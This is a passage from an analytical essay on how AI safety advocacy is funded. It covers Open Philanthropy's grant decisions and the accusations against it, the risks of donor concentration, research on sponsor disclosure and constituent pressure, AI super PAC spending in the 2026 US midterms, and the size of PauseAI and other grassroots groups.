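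Moskovitz gave a more personal account in an online discussion afterwards. He said that grants took up his attention, energy and political influence as well as his money, and that he felt responsible for grantees he could not know. He had disagreed with the results of enough grants that he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement by default. He would rather forgo some value than go on like that.

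This is an understandable way to feel about one's own money, but it means that professional grantmakers could study a project, decide it was worth funding, and still have to turn it down because one couple did not want to be associated with it. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it would set a higher bar for grants likely to take up much of Good Ventures' time.

Habryka thought the foundation had in effect blacklisted certain methods, associations and conclusions. He argued that AI risk is too poorly understood for a funder to decide in advance which conclusions researchers may reach. Moskovitz replied that he had tried making finer distinctions, without success. Based on Habryka's description of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, he accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect, but said he had not intended it.

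A chilling effect is hard to measure because it changes which proposals people write. If an organiser never submits an idea because they expect a funder to dislike it, grant databases won't show a refusal.

Funders also influence the agenda before anyone applies for a grant. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) explains that grantmakers also think up new projects and look for people to found them. He estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this job. If they direct $1 billion a year between them, which he expects soon, each will be responsible for roughly $17 million to $33 million. Hazell wants more grantmakers, and he credits the existing ones with starting organisations that would not otherwise exist. He is probably right, but this also means that some of the field's organisations began as a funder's idea.

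Every organisation, even one funded by dues, has to turn down projects, so none of this shows that Good Ventures chose badly. But a rejected applicant in AI safety has few other funders to approach. When foundations favoured moderate civil-rights groups, they changed the balance of a movement that already had its own income, which most AI safety groups lack.

### Did Open Philanthropy reject a pause to protect Anthropic?

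Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, makes a more serious accusation. Her group is separate from PauseAI and has its own leaders. Elmore was an effective altruist for about a decade, first as an organiser at Harvard and then as a researcher at Rethink Priorities. She says she lost that community because of her work for a pause.

In late 2025 she wrote that Open Philanthropy had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for refusing to explore a pause in AI development, as a policy or as something to campaign for. She now believes that Open Philanthropy lied to her and actually refused because it served Anthropic's interests.

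People close to Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz's early investment in the company was probably worth billions, according to a New York Times report quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. He had also been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna and later went to work for Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). The pause that Elmore wanted Open Philanthropy to support would have stopped Anthropic from building its most advanced models, so people close to the funder had something to lose.

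Moskovitz has long said that he would give away any returns, but he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit only in 2025, two years after the conversations Elmore describes. On the other hand, he told the Times that they had invested to promote safety, and he has repeatedly said in public that he worries Anthropic, and AI generally, is advancing too fast for society to control. Someone trying mainly to protect the share price would probably not say that in the run-up to a stock market listing.

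Elmore doesn't say what reasons Open Philanthropy gave her, so nobody else can judge whether they were nonsensical. She also offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone to have lied. She thinks most effective altruists reject a pause because they fear losing their access to AI companies and their reputation there. Many people in the field also thought a pause was impossible. A funder with no shares in Anthropic could have refused her for either reason.

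It is therefore plausible that Open Philanthropy turned the idea down, but Elmore has not shown that it did so to benefit Anthropic. Open Philanthropy could have made that suspicion easier to dismiss by publishing its reasons and leaving the decision to staff with no ties to the company.

The demand for a pause reached public debate despite the refusal. The Future of Life Institute, which had money from Buterin, organised its open letter the same year. Elmore also found other donors. In 2024, users of effective altruism's main online forum voted on how to divide a donation fund, and PauseAI US did very well but narrowly missed a share. Some ordinary members of the community were evidently more interested in her approach than its largest funder was. A field with several independent donors can survive one of them being wrong about a policy, but a group that needs a large grant may have to wait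 years for a donor who agrees with it.

### When one donor leaves

A cut that is a small share of a foundation's giving can force a grantee to close. If a foundation gives away $500 million a year, 5% of that is $25 million, enough to fund 50 groups with budgets of $500,000 each.

Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. The table compares a group with one donor to two groups that each have five donors giving equal amounts.

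| Who funds the group | Chance of losing any donor | Chance of losing over half its income | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five donors who decide independently | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Five donors who always leave together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A group with five independent donors will lose one quite often, but it will almost never have to close as a result. If all five react to the same events in the same way, they offer no more protection than a single donor. Real donors fall somewhere between these two cases.

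Open Philanthropy acknowledged after the 2024 cuts that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk. Moskovitz agreed, and said he had hoped that FTX's arrival meant the field would have several large donors. FTX had put $500 million into Anthropic, and the stake later sold for $884 million, according to Fortune. But the money went towards repaying the exchange's customers, not to nonprofits.

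Habryka accused Open Philanthropy of making the problem worse. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to help new donors give money away. He said that Open Philanthropy had declined to support either and had discouraged him from spending time on them. Another participant in the discussion objected that Jaan Tallinn was already paying for these projects, and that a fund supported by Open Philanthropy would not have been independent of it. Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged Habryka, and accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time.

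Rich donors are also easier to intimidate than a large membership, because a government that wanted to weaken AI safety advocacy would need to frighten only a few people. Moskovitz said in 2024 that he was anxious about retribution for his spending on national politics. He said he was willing to accept this, and there is no sign that he cut any AI grants because of it.

The uncertainty affects small organisations most. PauseAI's leaders, for example, warned in their 2026 appeal that the organisation would run out of money that October. But a membership base is not always safer. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament lost many of its members as the Cold War ended, and a foundation can promise three years' salaries in advance, which no subscriber can.

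### When AI shares fall

Many of the field's current and likely donors own shares in AI companies, which makes them more like the five donors who leave together. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to what their owners intend to give to charity. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world.

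A fall in AI companies' share prices would also reduce donations to small nonprofits. Suppose a nonprofit has ten donors who each give $100,000 a year, and eight of them give a fixed share of their wealth, which is entirely in AI companies. If the shares halve in value, the nonprofit loses $400,000 of its $1 million in annual donations.

Anthropic designed its own charitable fund to grow faster than the company. According to Anthropic, the fund starts with 5% of shares, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, the fund would start with $75 billion. If the company's value then grew by half, to $2.25 trillion, the fund could hold 7%, or $157.5 billion, more than double its starting value.

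Anthropic presents this as a way to give the public a larger share of its success. It would also give every nonprofit hoping for a grant from the fund a reason to want the company to grow quickly, though some safety researchers think the company should slow down. Because the shares may not be used for lobbying, this incentive would affect researchers and charities more than political campaigners.

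Advocates of a pause could also lose much of their funding if they succeed, because a treaty that stopped the development of the most advanced AI would probably reduce the value of the companies developing it. Even a widely believed warning might reduce it somewhat. Pollard lists warnings about AI's risks among the causes of the sector's recent volatility, along with high borrowing costs and turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia.

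A nonprofit can protect itself by keeping reserves or by asking donors to sell some shares as soon as they are allowed to and set the money aside.

### Does learning about a sponsor reduce trust?

If patron funding harms a group's credibility, people should trust the group less once they learn who pays for it. Several researchers have tested a similar prediction, mostly with companies or foreign governments as the sponsor.

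*The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity* (Lock and Seele, 2017) used a real case from a Swiss referendum on executive pay. A student job agency, acting for the public relations firm that ran the campaign against the proposal, had looked for people to pose as critical citizens and post comments under invented names. Some business students at a German university read an account of this, and others read a version in which the activism was genuine. Those who read about the fake activists trusted the organisation less and thought it less authentic.

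The experiment had only 82 usable answers, and trust was low even among students who read about genuine activists. It also tested how people react to an organisation that lies, so it is much more relevant to OpenAI's child-safety coalition than to a think tank that lists Coefficient Giving among its donors.

A group may influence people who don't trust it. DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing* (2011) describes an experiment in which participants visited astroturf websites about global warming. They found the sites less trustworthy, but still became less sure that humans were causing climate change. Those who cared least about the subject changed their minds the most. Naming ExxonMobil as a site's funder made no difference, although DeSmog wonders whether the name meant much to the participants.

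*How Affiliation Disclosure and Control Over User-Generated Comments Affects Consumer Health Knowledge*, an experiment on drug advertising, found a clearer effect of naming the sponsor. About 400 people saw an infographic from a health organisation, and some versions disclosed that a drug company had paid for it. People who saw the disclosure thought the organisation and the company were more closely connected. This perceived connection reduced their trust in the organisation by an estimated 0.45 points on the researchers' scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.69).

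The effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for suspicions that the company controlled which readers' comments appeared and that the commenters worked with it. This may be because people mind a sponsor's control more than its money. But funding may reduce trust by making people suspect control, in which case adjusting for that suspicion would hide a real effect.

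The largest of these experiments concerned foreign money. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin described an imaginary protest against an oil pipeline to about 2,500 Americans and 2,600 Canadians. Some participants also read that a foreign government or interest had funded or helped the protesters. Those who did were less willing to see the government make concessions and more willing to support harsh policing, and even the environmentalists among them turned against the protesters.

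It did not matter whether the help came from Norway, Russia or Saudi Arabia, or whether it arrived before or after the protests began. The finding on timing is evidence against the idea that older movements were more credible because people had joined before large donors took an interest. Having members before large donors does make a movement more independent, but the public may not care.

People may well react less strongly to funding from a billionaire in their own country than to funding from a foreign government. The experiment is a closer guide to what happens when opponents accuse activists of taking foreign money. PauseAI's leaders write that parts of the AI industry already portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants.

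*How interest groups influence public opinion* offers some reassurance to groups with unpopular donors. In its survey experiment, the quality of the arguments affected respondents' opinions more than the name of the group making them. The experiment took place in three countries, including France and Germany, and concerned a proposed trade deal between the European Union and the United States. Respondents read strong or weak arguments, some of which came from a named business association or environmental group. They did notice the source. Of those who read a weak argument from the business association, 45% could tell that the association strongly supported the deal, compared with 31% of those who read no such argument.

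On this evidence, an AI safety group that is open about its funding and has a good case probably loses little with the general public. A group that hides its donors risks much more, and puts similar groups at risk too. *Once bitten, twice shy* found that people who had seen one organisation betray someone's trust were less likely to trust another of the same kind, especially if the organisations were charities. AI safety groups often share donors, staff and offices, so critics can easily present one group's deception as typical of all of them.

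Legislators may care more than the public does about who funds an advocacy group. A legislator who hears the same claim from a company and a nonprofit might treat the nonprofit as an independent check, but it is a poor check if its donors own shares in the company.

### Do legislators respond to constituents?

Advocates without members may also lose credibility because legislators hear from their experts but never from voters. This loss is large only if messages from voters change what legislators do. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole 2014) provides the best evidence that they do. It reports an experiment in Michigan during a real campaign for a law against bullying in schools.

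In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned state legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents, or none. A consulting firm rang people in each district, described the bill, and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. If they agreed, the firm put them straight through to the legislator's office. Legislators in the groups that received calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

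A gain of 12 points is large enough to pass a bill that would otherwise get 45 votes in a chamber of 100. But Bergan (2015) also reports that 65 calls worked no better than 22, perhaps because state legislators rarely hear from constituents and notice even a few calls. He expects smaller effects on issues that get more publicity and divide the parties more clearly. By late 2026, AI was getting far more publicity than school bullying did in Michigan in 2011.

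In an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, an average of only three emails raised support for a bill by 20 points. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on whether such campaigns are worth the effort, notes that each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. Members of the US Congress were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. The essay's rough model suggests that changing the result of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. These are guesses about scale, because the model relies on only two experiments and its range for Congress runs from 810,000 to 17 million.

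The same essay describes four experiments in which professional lobbyists contacted state legislators and had no significant effect on their positions. These experiments are weak evidence that voters are more persuasive than lobbyists, because they involved only three lobbyists, who met each legislator once or twice. Lobbyists usually say that their influence comes from relationships they build over years.

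These results support PauseAI's view that politicians respond to the public, but they give less support to its argument for a mass membership. The callers in Michigan were real constituents who agreed with the bill, but they didn't have to be members of anything. A consulting firm found them, and a wealthy donor could hire a similar firm. A membership base would be more useful in a long campaign, because members can call again next month without anyone having to recruit new callers. They may also remember how the legislator voted.

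PauseAI's own evidence is its February 2026 conversation with the MEP Saskia Bricmont, which da Rui and Fournes describe in two ways. In the summary of their appeal, they write that an unnamed MEP "could not act without public support". Later they name Bricmont and write only that she agreed with them and asked for more public support.

Only the first version makes public support a condition for doing anything. PauseAI was raising money to build that support, so it had an interest in that version. Bricmont's own account would help show which version is accurate, as would a record of what she did in Parliament afterwards.

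### Should private wealth steer public policy?

Some political theorists would object to a donor's influence even if the donor chose well and lost nobody's trust. Rob Reich of Stanford University argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is a form of power that needs the same scrutiny as other forms. Voters can remove a politician and customers can leave a company, but the public can't do much about a foundation whose choices it dislikes.

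The public also helps pay for those choices. If a donor can deduct a $1 million gift from income taxed at 35%, the donor's tax bill falls by $350,000. The government must then raise the money elsewhere or spend less, although other taxpayers had no say in the cause. This objection applies to think tanks and fellowships with charitable status, but less to 501(c)(4) lobbying groups, because donors generally can't deduct gifts to them.

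In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that generous and effective gifts can still undermine equality between citizens, for example when donors decide what is good for other people without giving them a say. On this view, Moskovitz's and Tallinn's grants might save lives and still be open to objection. How much risk to accept from AI is a question for everyone, and a few rich people have had an unusually large part in framing it.

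Supporters of philanthropy reply that donors can fund causes that governments and markets neglect. Reich accepts a version of this, in which foundations can run long, risky experiments because they don't face elections or shareholders. AI safety is a good example. Coefficient's Alexander Berger told Smith in an interview that the subject seemed much weirder when his organisation took an interest about ten years earlier. People who are not yet born would also have a great deal to lose from a catastrophe, but they cannot vote or pay dues.

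This is a strong argument for paying researchers to investigate a danger that others ignore, but a weaker one for paying people to get a particular law passed, once voters know about the issue and can form their own views.

Berger has also answered the related charge that his organisation's style of giving ignores the American democratic institutions that made its donors' fortunes possible. According to The Next Web, he replied that Coefficient does fund work in the United States, but that such work already has comparatively many other funders. This is a sensible answer to the question of where money does the most good, but it doesn't address Reich and Saunders-Hastings's question of who should decide that.

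Another reply is that the donors want roughly what the public wants. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Elmore says that 70 to 80% of people like the idea of a pause once someone explains it, though she cites no poll and has an obvious interest in the figure being high.

Broad support like this makes it hard to claim that donors are forcing regulation on an unwilling country. But donors still decide which rules get a team of lawyers and lobbyists, and someone who wants "rules" may have in mind protection against fraud, privacy laws or limits on what children can use. In the Seismic Foundation's research, people worried less about extinction than about losing their jobs.

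The most practical reply is that the other side has rich donors too. Leading the Future can draw on the fortunes of Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, and if safety advocates refused large gifts on principle, legislators would hear mainly from the industry. This is a good reason for advocates to take the money under the present rules, but it doesn't answer Saunders-Hastings's objection, because a contest between two groups of very rich people still leaves everyone else out. Both sides may also neglect issues that matter to the public but not to their donors.

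According to The Next Web, Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, or about $150,000 per fellow. Many charities will welcome the help, but a nonprofit that relies on staff paid for by an AI company may find it harder to criticise that company.

A membership base would give advocates a better, though imperfect, claim to speak for the public. People who join campaigns or phone their legislators are not a random sample of voters, and Bergan and Cole do not claim that these calls represent what all constituents want. But members can at least leave, stop paying or, in some organisations, vote out the leaders.

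## Can donor money win elections without members?

Donor money let AI safety advocates play a part in congressional races across the United States in 2026, which they had too few members to do without it. There is little evidence that the money decided any of those races. In the most expensive one, safety groups far outspent the industry's main super PAC, and their candidate still lost. The industry's super PAC also did badly, partly because OpenAI employees objected to the company president's support for it.

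### Who spent what

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats.

Leading the Future promised more than $100 million when it launched in August 2025. It had raised only $50.8 million by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), which used the network's first campaign finance report to the Federal Election Commission. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, eventually gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

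*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) behind Public First, on the condition that the group not spend it on elections. Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million himself. A gift with such a condition can still help a campaign indirectly, because it pays for the group's other work and frees other money for candidates.

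The Guardrails Alliance started in June 2026 with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026). By mid-October, its super PAC and 501(c)(4) had raised a combined $11.7 million. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) puts election spending by AI safety groups and individual donors at $48 million by then. Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

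A count made two weeks later from FEC filings seems to reverse the order. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found over $29 million from groups that promote AI and $21 million from groups sceptical of it. But Rouhandeh names just two candidates who had received more than $1 million in support from the sceptics, and neither is Alex Bores, on whom safety groups spent far more than that. The $21 million therefore seems to leave out the safety groups' biggest race.

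Two days after the election, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that all AI super PACs together had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future spent about $10 million of this on the general election. Even if the mid-October figure included none of that $10 million, the network's total would be $38.4 million, less than half of the $79 million. Groups that want stricter rules probably spent most of the rest.

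In these elections, at least, advocates seem to have spent more than the industry's main network, though they often justify taking large gifts by pointing to the industry's money.

### Alex Bores

Bores, a New York state assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him.

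Estimates of the spending in support of Bores vary. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million. Fortune (2026) counted $19 million from all the super PACs that favour AI safety. By these estimates, Bores's supporters spent between 1.6 and 2.4 times as much as Leading the Future.

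Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who took 39% of the vote without heavy spending by either side's AI groups. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them. He had also campaigned on AI safety, and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Lasher's position on AI may be one reason for the result, since voters who cared about the subject did not have to choose Bores. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to keep one supporter of regulation out of Congress, but the winner supports it too. The network may have hoped to frighten candidates elsewhere, but its campaign alarmed some donors into opposing it. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi he began to give after seeing what Leading the Future was doing. He did not want politicians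 to feel they had to keep quiet about AI.

### The November results

According to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress on 3 November. Data centres are large buildings full of the computers AI companies need, and many people who live nearby blame them for higher electricity bills.

The AI industry's most expensive loss in a competitive race was in South Carolina. Darline Graham, a Republican, had filled her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in July. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her, by Stan's count. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), the writer Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, counted nearly $4.1 million of AI money.

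Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". One television advertisement claimed that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". The donations gave her opponents something to attack, but they probably did not cause her difficulties. Rouhandeh argues that the industry was trying to save its allies in an increasingly hostile climate, and Graham had said in an August debate that the country needed to build data centres. A poll in late October showed the candidates tied.

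White gives the spending and results for these other races:

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 8th House District | Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican, Gabe Evans. You Can Push Back, a super PAC focused on AI regulation, spent $977,000 for the Democrat in his primary. | Manny Rutinel, Democrat |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million for the Republican, Mike Rogers. | Abdul El-Sayed, Democrat |
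| North Carolina, 1st House District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for the Republican, Laurie Buckhout, in her primary. Guardrails later spent $612,000 against her. | Don Davis, Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd House District | Public First spent $960,000 for the Republican, Rhett Marques, in his primary. | Shomari Figures, Democrat |

The Democrat won all four of these races and the one in South Carolina, so you could have predicted all five results from party alone, without knowing anything about AI. Always picking Public First's candidate would have been right in Colorado but wrong in Alabama, where Figures won even though the new district boundaries favoured Republicans. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost.

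There was at least one exception. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, kept his seat after receiving $263,000 of support from Public First in his primary. But a cryptocurrency network spent $13.5 million against his opponent, so Public First's contribution is unlikely to have decided the result.

Rutinel's win over a sitting Republican is the safety donors' best result. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) describes a bill he had sponsored as the nation's first comprehensive AI bill. But he won in a year when Democrats were also beating Republicans in Texas, Iowa and Kansas.

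The Michigan race is better evidence that a candidate can win while talking about AI. El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election, proposed banning superintelligence, and had Guardrails' backing. He also tied AI to jobs and the cost of living, and attacked Rogers for benefiting from Elon Musk's money, so it is hard to tell which part of his message worked.

Scott Wiener, a Democrat who wrote California's AI transparency legislation, ran for the House in the state's 11th District. In October Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC that supported him. Whatever its result, his race is a poor test of whether donor money can win elections, because White did not include it among the competitive ones. Wiener had also spent years working on AI safety before these super PACs existed, so the donors were supporting a politician who already agreed with them.

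Guardrails opposed some Democrats too, and others in the party warned that this could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI. In California's 34th District, however, the Democrat Jimmy Gomez lost to a progressive challenger in an "AI proxy battle", according to *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an *In These Times* opinion article by two organisers from the campaign group Make the Road Action. The organisers attribute the wider backlash to voters' own worries about electricity bills and jobs, which they heard about while knocking on doors.

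Rich donors with no particular interest in AI also did badly that night. Gioino (2026) reports in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* that Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that two billionaires, Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, lost their own races. If voters were turning against Republicans and billionaires in general, that would explain most of the AI results.

### Why wins are weak evidence

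By July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC. But a super PAC can get a high success rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, so this record doesn't prove that the money worked.

Suppose a donor-funded group supports 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and five who each have a 50% chance. It can expect 21 or 22 of the 25 to win, or about 86%, even if its money doesn't change a single vote.

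Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White thinks such groups support safe candidates partly to reward loyalty and partly to improve their record.

A winning candidate may also have had other help. Jessica Steinmann won a Republican primary in Texas after Leading the Future spent $500,000 on her, but she had Donald Trump's endorsement (Axios, *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*, 2026).

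Losses can mislead in the same way. If donors rush to help candidates who are in trouble, as they seem to have done with Graham, their money will look useless or even harmful. Donors' reasons for choosing a candidate often also affect who wins. The study of phone calls to Michigan legislators avoided this problem by randomly choosing which legislators received calls.

Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, according to White. They spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns and $28.3 million on the winning ones. These totals are weak evidence about AI spending because the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million of the losing amount on one Senate race in Ohio.

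Money can also influence politicians without winning elections. A legislator who sees a rival face $8 million of hostile advertising may decide to avoid the issue of AI without anyone knowing why. White thinks much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from this kind of fear, and that its losses have weakened that power. El-Sayed and Lasher were evidently not afraid to call for regulation, but candidates who stayed silent out of fear are much harder to count.

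The midterms also can't show whether members would have done better than money, because no AI safety group had a membership large enough to compare. They do show that the money mostly failed to build a constituency around AI. Public First and Leading the Future largely avoided mentioning AI in their television and digital advertisements, according to Curi. This may have been sensible if other subjects moved more votes, but it gave voters no reason to remember a candidate's position on AI at the next election. Guardrails and a newer Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, did campaign openly on AI.

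### Why did Leading the Future falter?

OpenAI has always said that Leading the Future does not represent it. The company said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, that it had never given to a super PAC and that the Brockmans' support was personal.

Few people in Washington seem to have believed this. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, wrote in a comment quoted by the newsletter Obsolete that congressional offices often described Leading the Future's wishes as OpenAI's. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had helped set up the network. One of the network's operatives called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, although OpenAI denied funding it.

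Many OpenAI employees did not want their company associated with a campaign against AI regulation. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Lehane to explain OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC. About ten days after the company's post, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more. Leading the Future had been expecting a second $25 million from the couple early in the year. The public learned of the decision only on 30 September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

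Brockman's message is good evidence that the protests mattered, and Lovely (2026) credits the staff in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. But the protests may not have been his only reason for backing down, since he had already said in May that he disagreed with some of the super PAC's spending decisions.

Other supporters lost interest. A colleague said that Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, regretted his gift. The network reported no new donations between July and September. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

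But Leading the Future had plenty of money when it did so little in the autumn. It had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and still had just over $20 million after the election. Most of what it spent that autumn went to safe seats. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The network said that regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate and that it was building a broad coalition. Hashim and Irwin think it had strayed from its original purpose because voters overwhelmingly wanted regulation.

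There is good evidence that voters were hostile. In September, a CNN poll found that more than 75% of respondents had fears or concerns about AI's growth. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much the public disliked the building boom.

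The Guardrails Alliance's sister organisation also surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*. This is weaker evidence, because Guardrails had an interest in the answer and many voters never find out who paid for an advertisement. If the finding is right, support from Public First could also put voters off a candidate, because it is an AI super PAC network backed by an AI company.

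Safety donors are not responsible for much of the hostility to data centres. People object to higher electricity bills and large building sites nearby, whether or not they have heard of Public First. They may want fewer data centres without caring whether an AI system could escape human control.

### Are AI company employees a base or another elite?

Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance in July. That is an average of about $31,000 each, and less than 2% of the $11.7 million Guardrails had raised by October.

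These gifts look much more like patron funding than dues. A handful of donations in one summer doesn't show that anyone will keep giving or turn out when asked. Other donors in Curi's count include Eliosoff and a researcher at Redwood Research. The donors as a group outnumber the field's old patrons and are much less rich, but they come from the same small professional world.

The employees' protests achieved far more than their donations. The gift Brockman cancelled was more than 100 times as large as the seven employees' contributions. Obsolete argues that AI researchers have this power because a company that angers them risks losing people it can't easily replace. Their power is similar to that of skilled workers in a labor dispute, and ordinary donors don't have it.

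Pressure from AI researchers works much better on their employers than on legislators. Few AI researchers vote in Ohio or South Carolina, so senators from those states have no reason to fear them at an election. The researchers also have no union to collect dues, elect leaders or keep up the pressure once the angriest of them have left. For now they are another elite, though they can sometimes stop their bosses from spending money against AI regulation.

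The unions that helped to pay for Guardrails have what these employees lack: dues-paying members who vote in districts across the country.

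## How large are PauseAI and the other grassroots groups?

The AI safety groups that recruit ordinary people are still very small. PauseAI has national groups in more than 15 countries, but it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, and its most developed chapter, in France, has just over 100 paying members. In the autumn of 2026, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and about 1,000 joined its march in London that November. It is too early to know how many of them will pay, volunteer or come back.

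### Members, volunteers, sign-ups and marchers

Most of the numbers that describe support for AI safety groups include people who do too little to count as a membership base.

| What people did | How many | Group and date |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to be members | Just over 100 | PauseAI France, mid-2026 |
| Helped behind the scenes for more than three hours a month | About 20 | PauseAI UK, spring 2026 |
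| Took part fairly reliably when asked | About 100 | PauseAI UK, spring 2026 |
| Applied to volunteer | About 200 a month | PauseAI worldwide, mid-2026 |
| Joined an online chat server | More than 2,000 | PauseAI worldwide, undated |
| Signed up to a campaign | Tens of thousands | PauseAI UK, September 2026 |
| Subscribed to a newsletter | Perhaps 100,000 | ControlAI, mid-2026 |
| Marched | About 1,000 | PauseAI UK, November 2026 |

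The figures for French members and volunteer applications come from da Rui and Fournes's appeal for funds, and the chat server figure comes from an undated PauseAI roadmap. PauseAI UK's organisers estimated the number of their own volunteers. Foot (2026) reported the September sign-ups in a local London newspaper article, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. The ControlAI figure is the least reliable because it comes from a commenter on the appeal who was working from memory.

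Only the top three rows clearly describe a membership base. If each of the 15 or so national groups had 100 committed people, PauseAI would have had about 1,500 before the surge in September. That is probably too high, because Britain and France have two of its strongest chapters and some others are very new. Da Rui and Fournes write of "thousands of supporters and volunteers", which may well be true if they are counting everyone on the chat server.

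Applications are also a poor guide to the number of active volunteers, because PauseAI's leaders admit that newcomers arrive faster than the organisation can take them in. Two hundred applications a month is 2,400 a year. If one applicant in ten became active, PauseAI would gain 240 volunteers a year, minus those who left.

PauseAI had no way to track participation until early 2026, when it introduced Activoice, an online tool for emailing politicians. The first campaign to use it produced thousands of emails across 14 countries. If the total were 5,000, that would average about 360 per country, and some people may have sent more than one.

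### How the federation works

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 as a server on Discord, a chat platform. People who joined online started groups in their own countries, often alone, by handing out flyers or writing to politicians. Most had never campaigned before. Some groups closed when one or two key volunteers moved away or became busy.

In December 2025 PauseAI began to turn this network into a more conventional organisation. A small paid executive team that reports to a board now sets its direction, a job previously done by a leadership team of about 20 people, with different members at each meeting. Maxime Fournes, who built the French chapter during two years of unpaid full-time work, is chief executive, and Meindertsma sits on the board.

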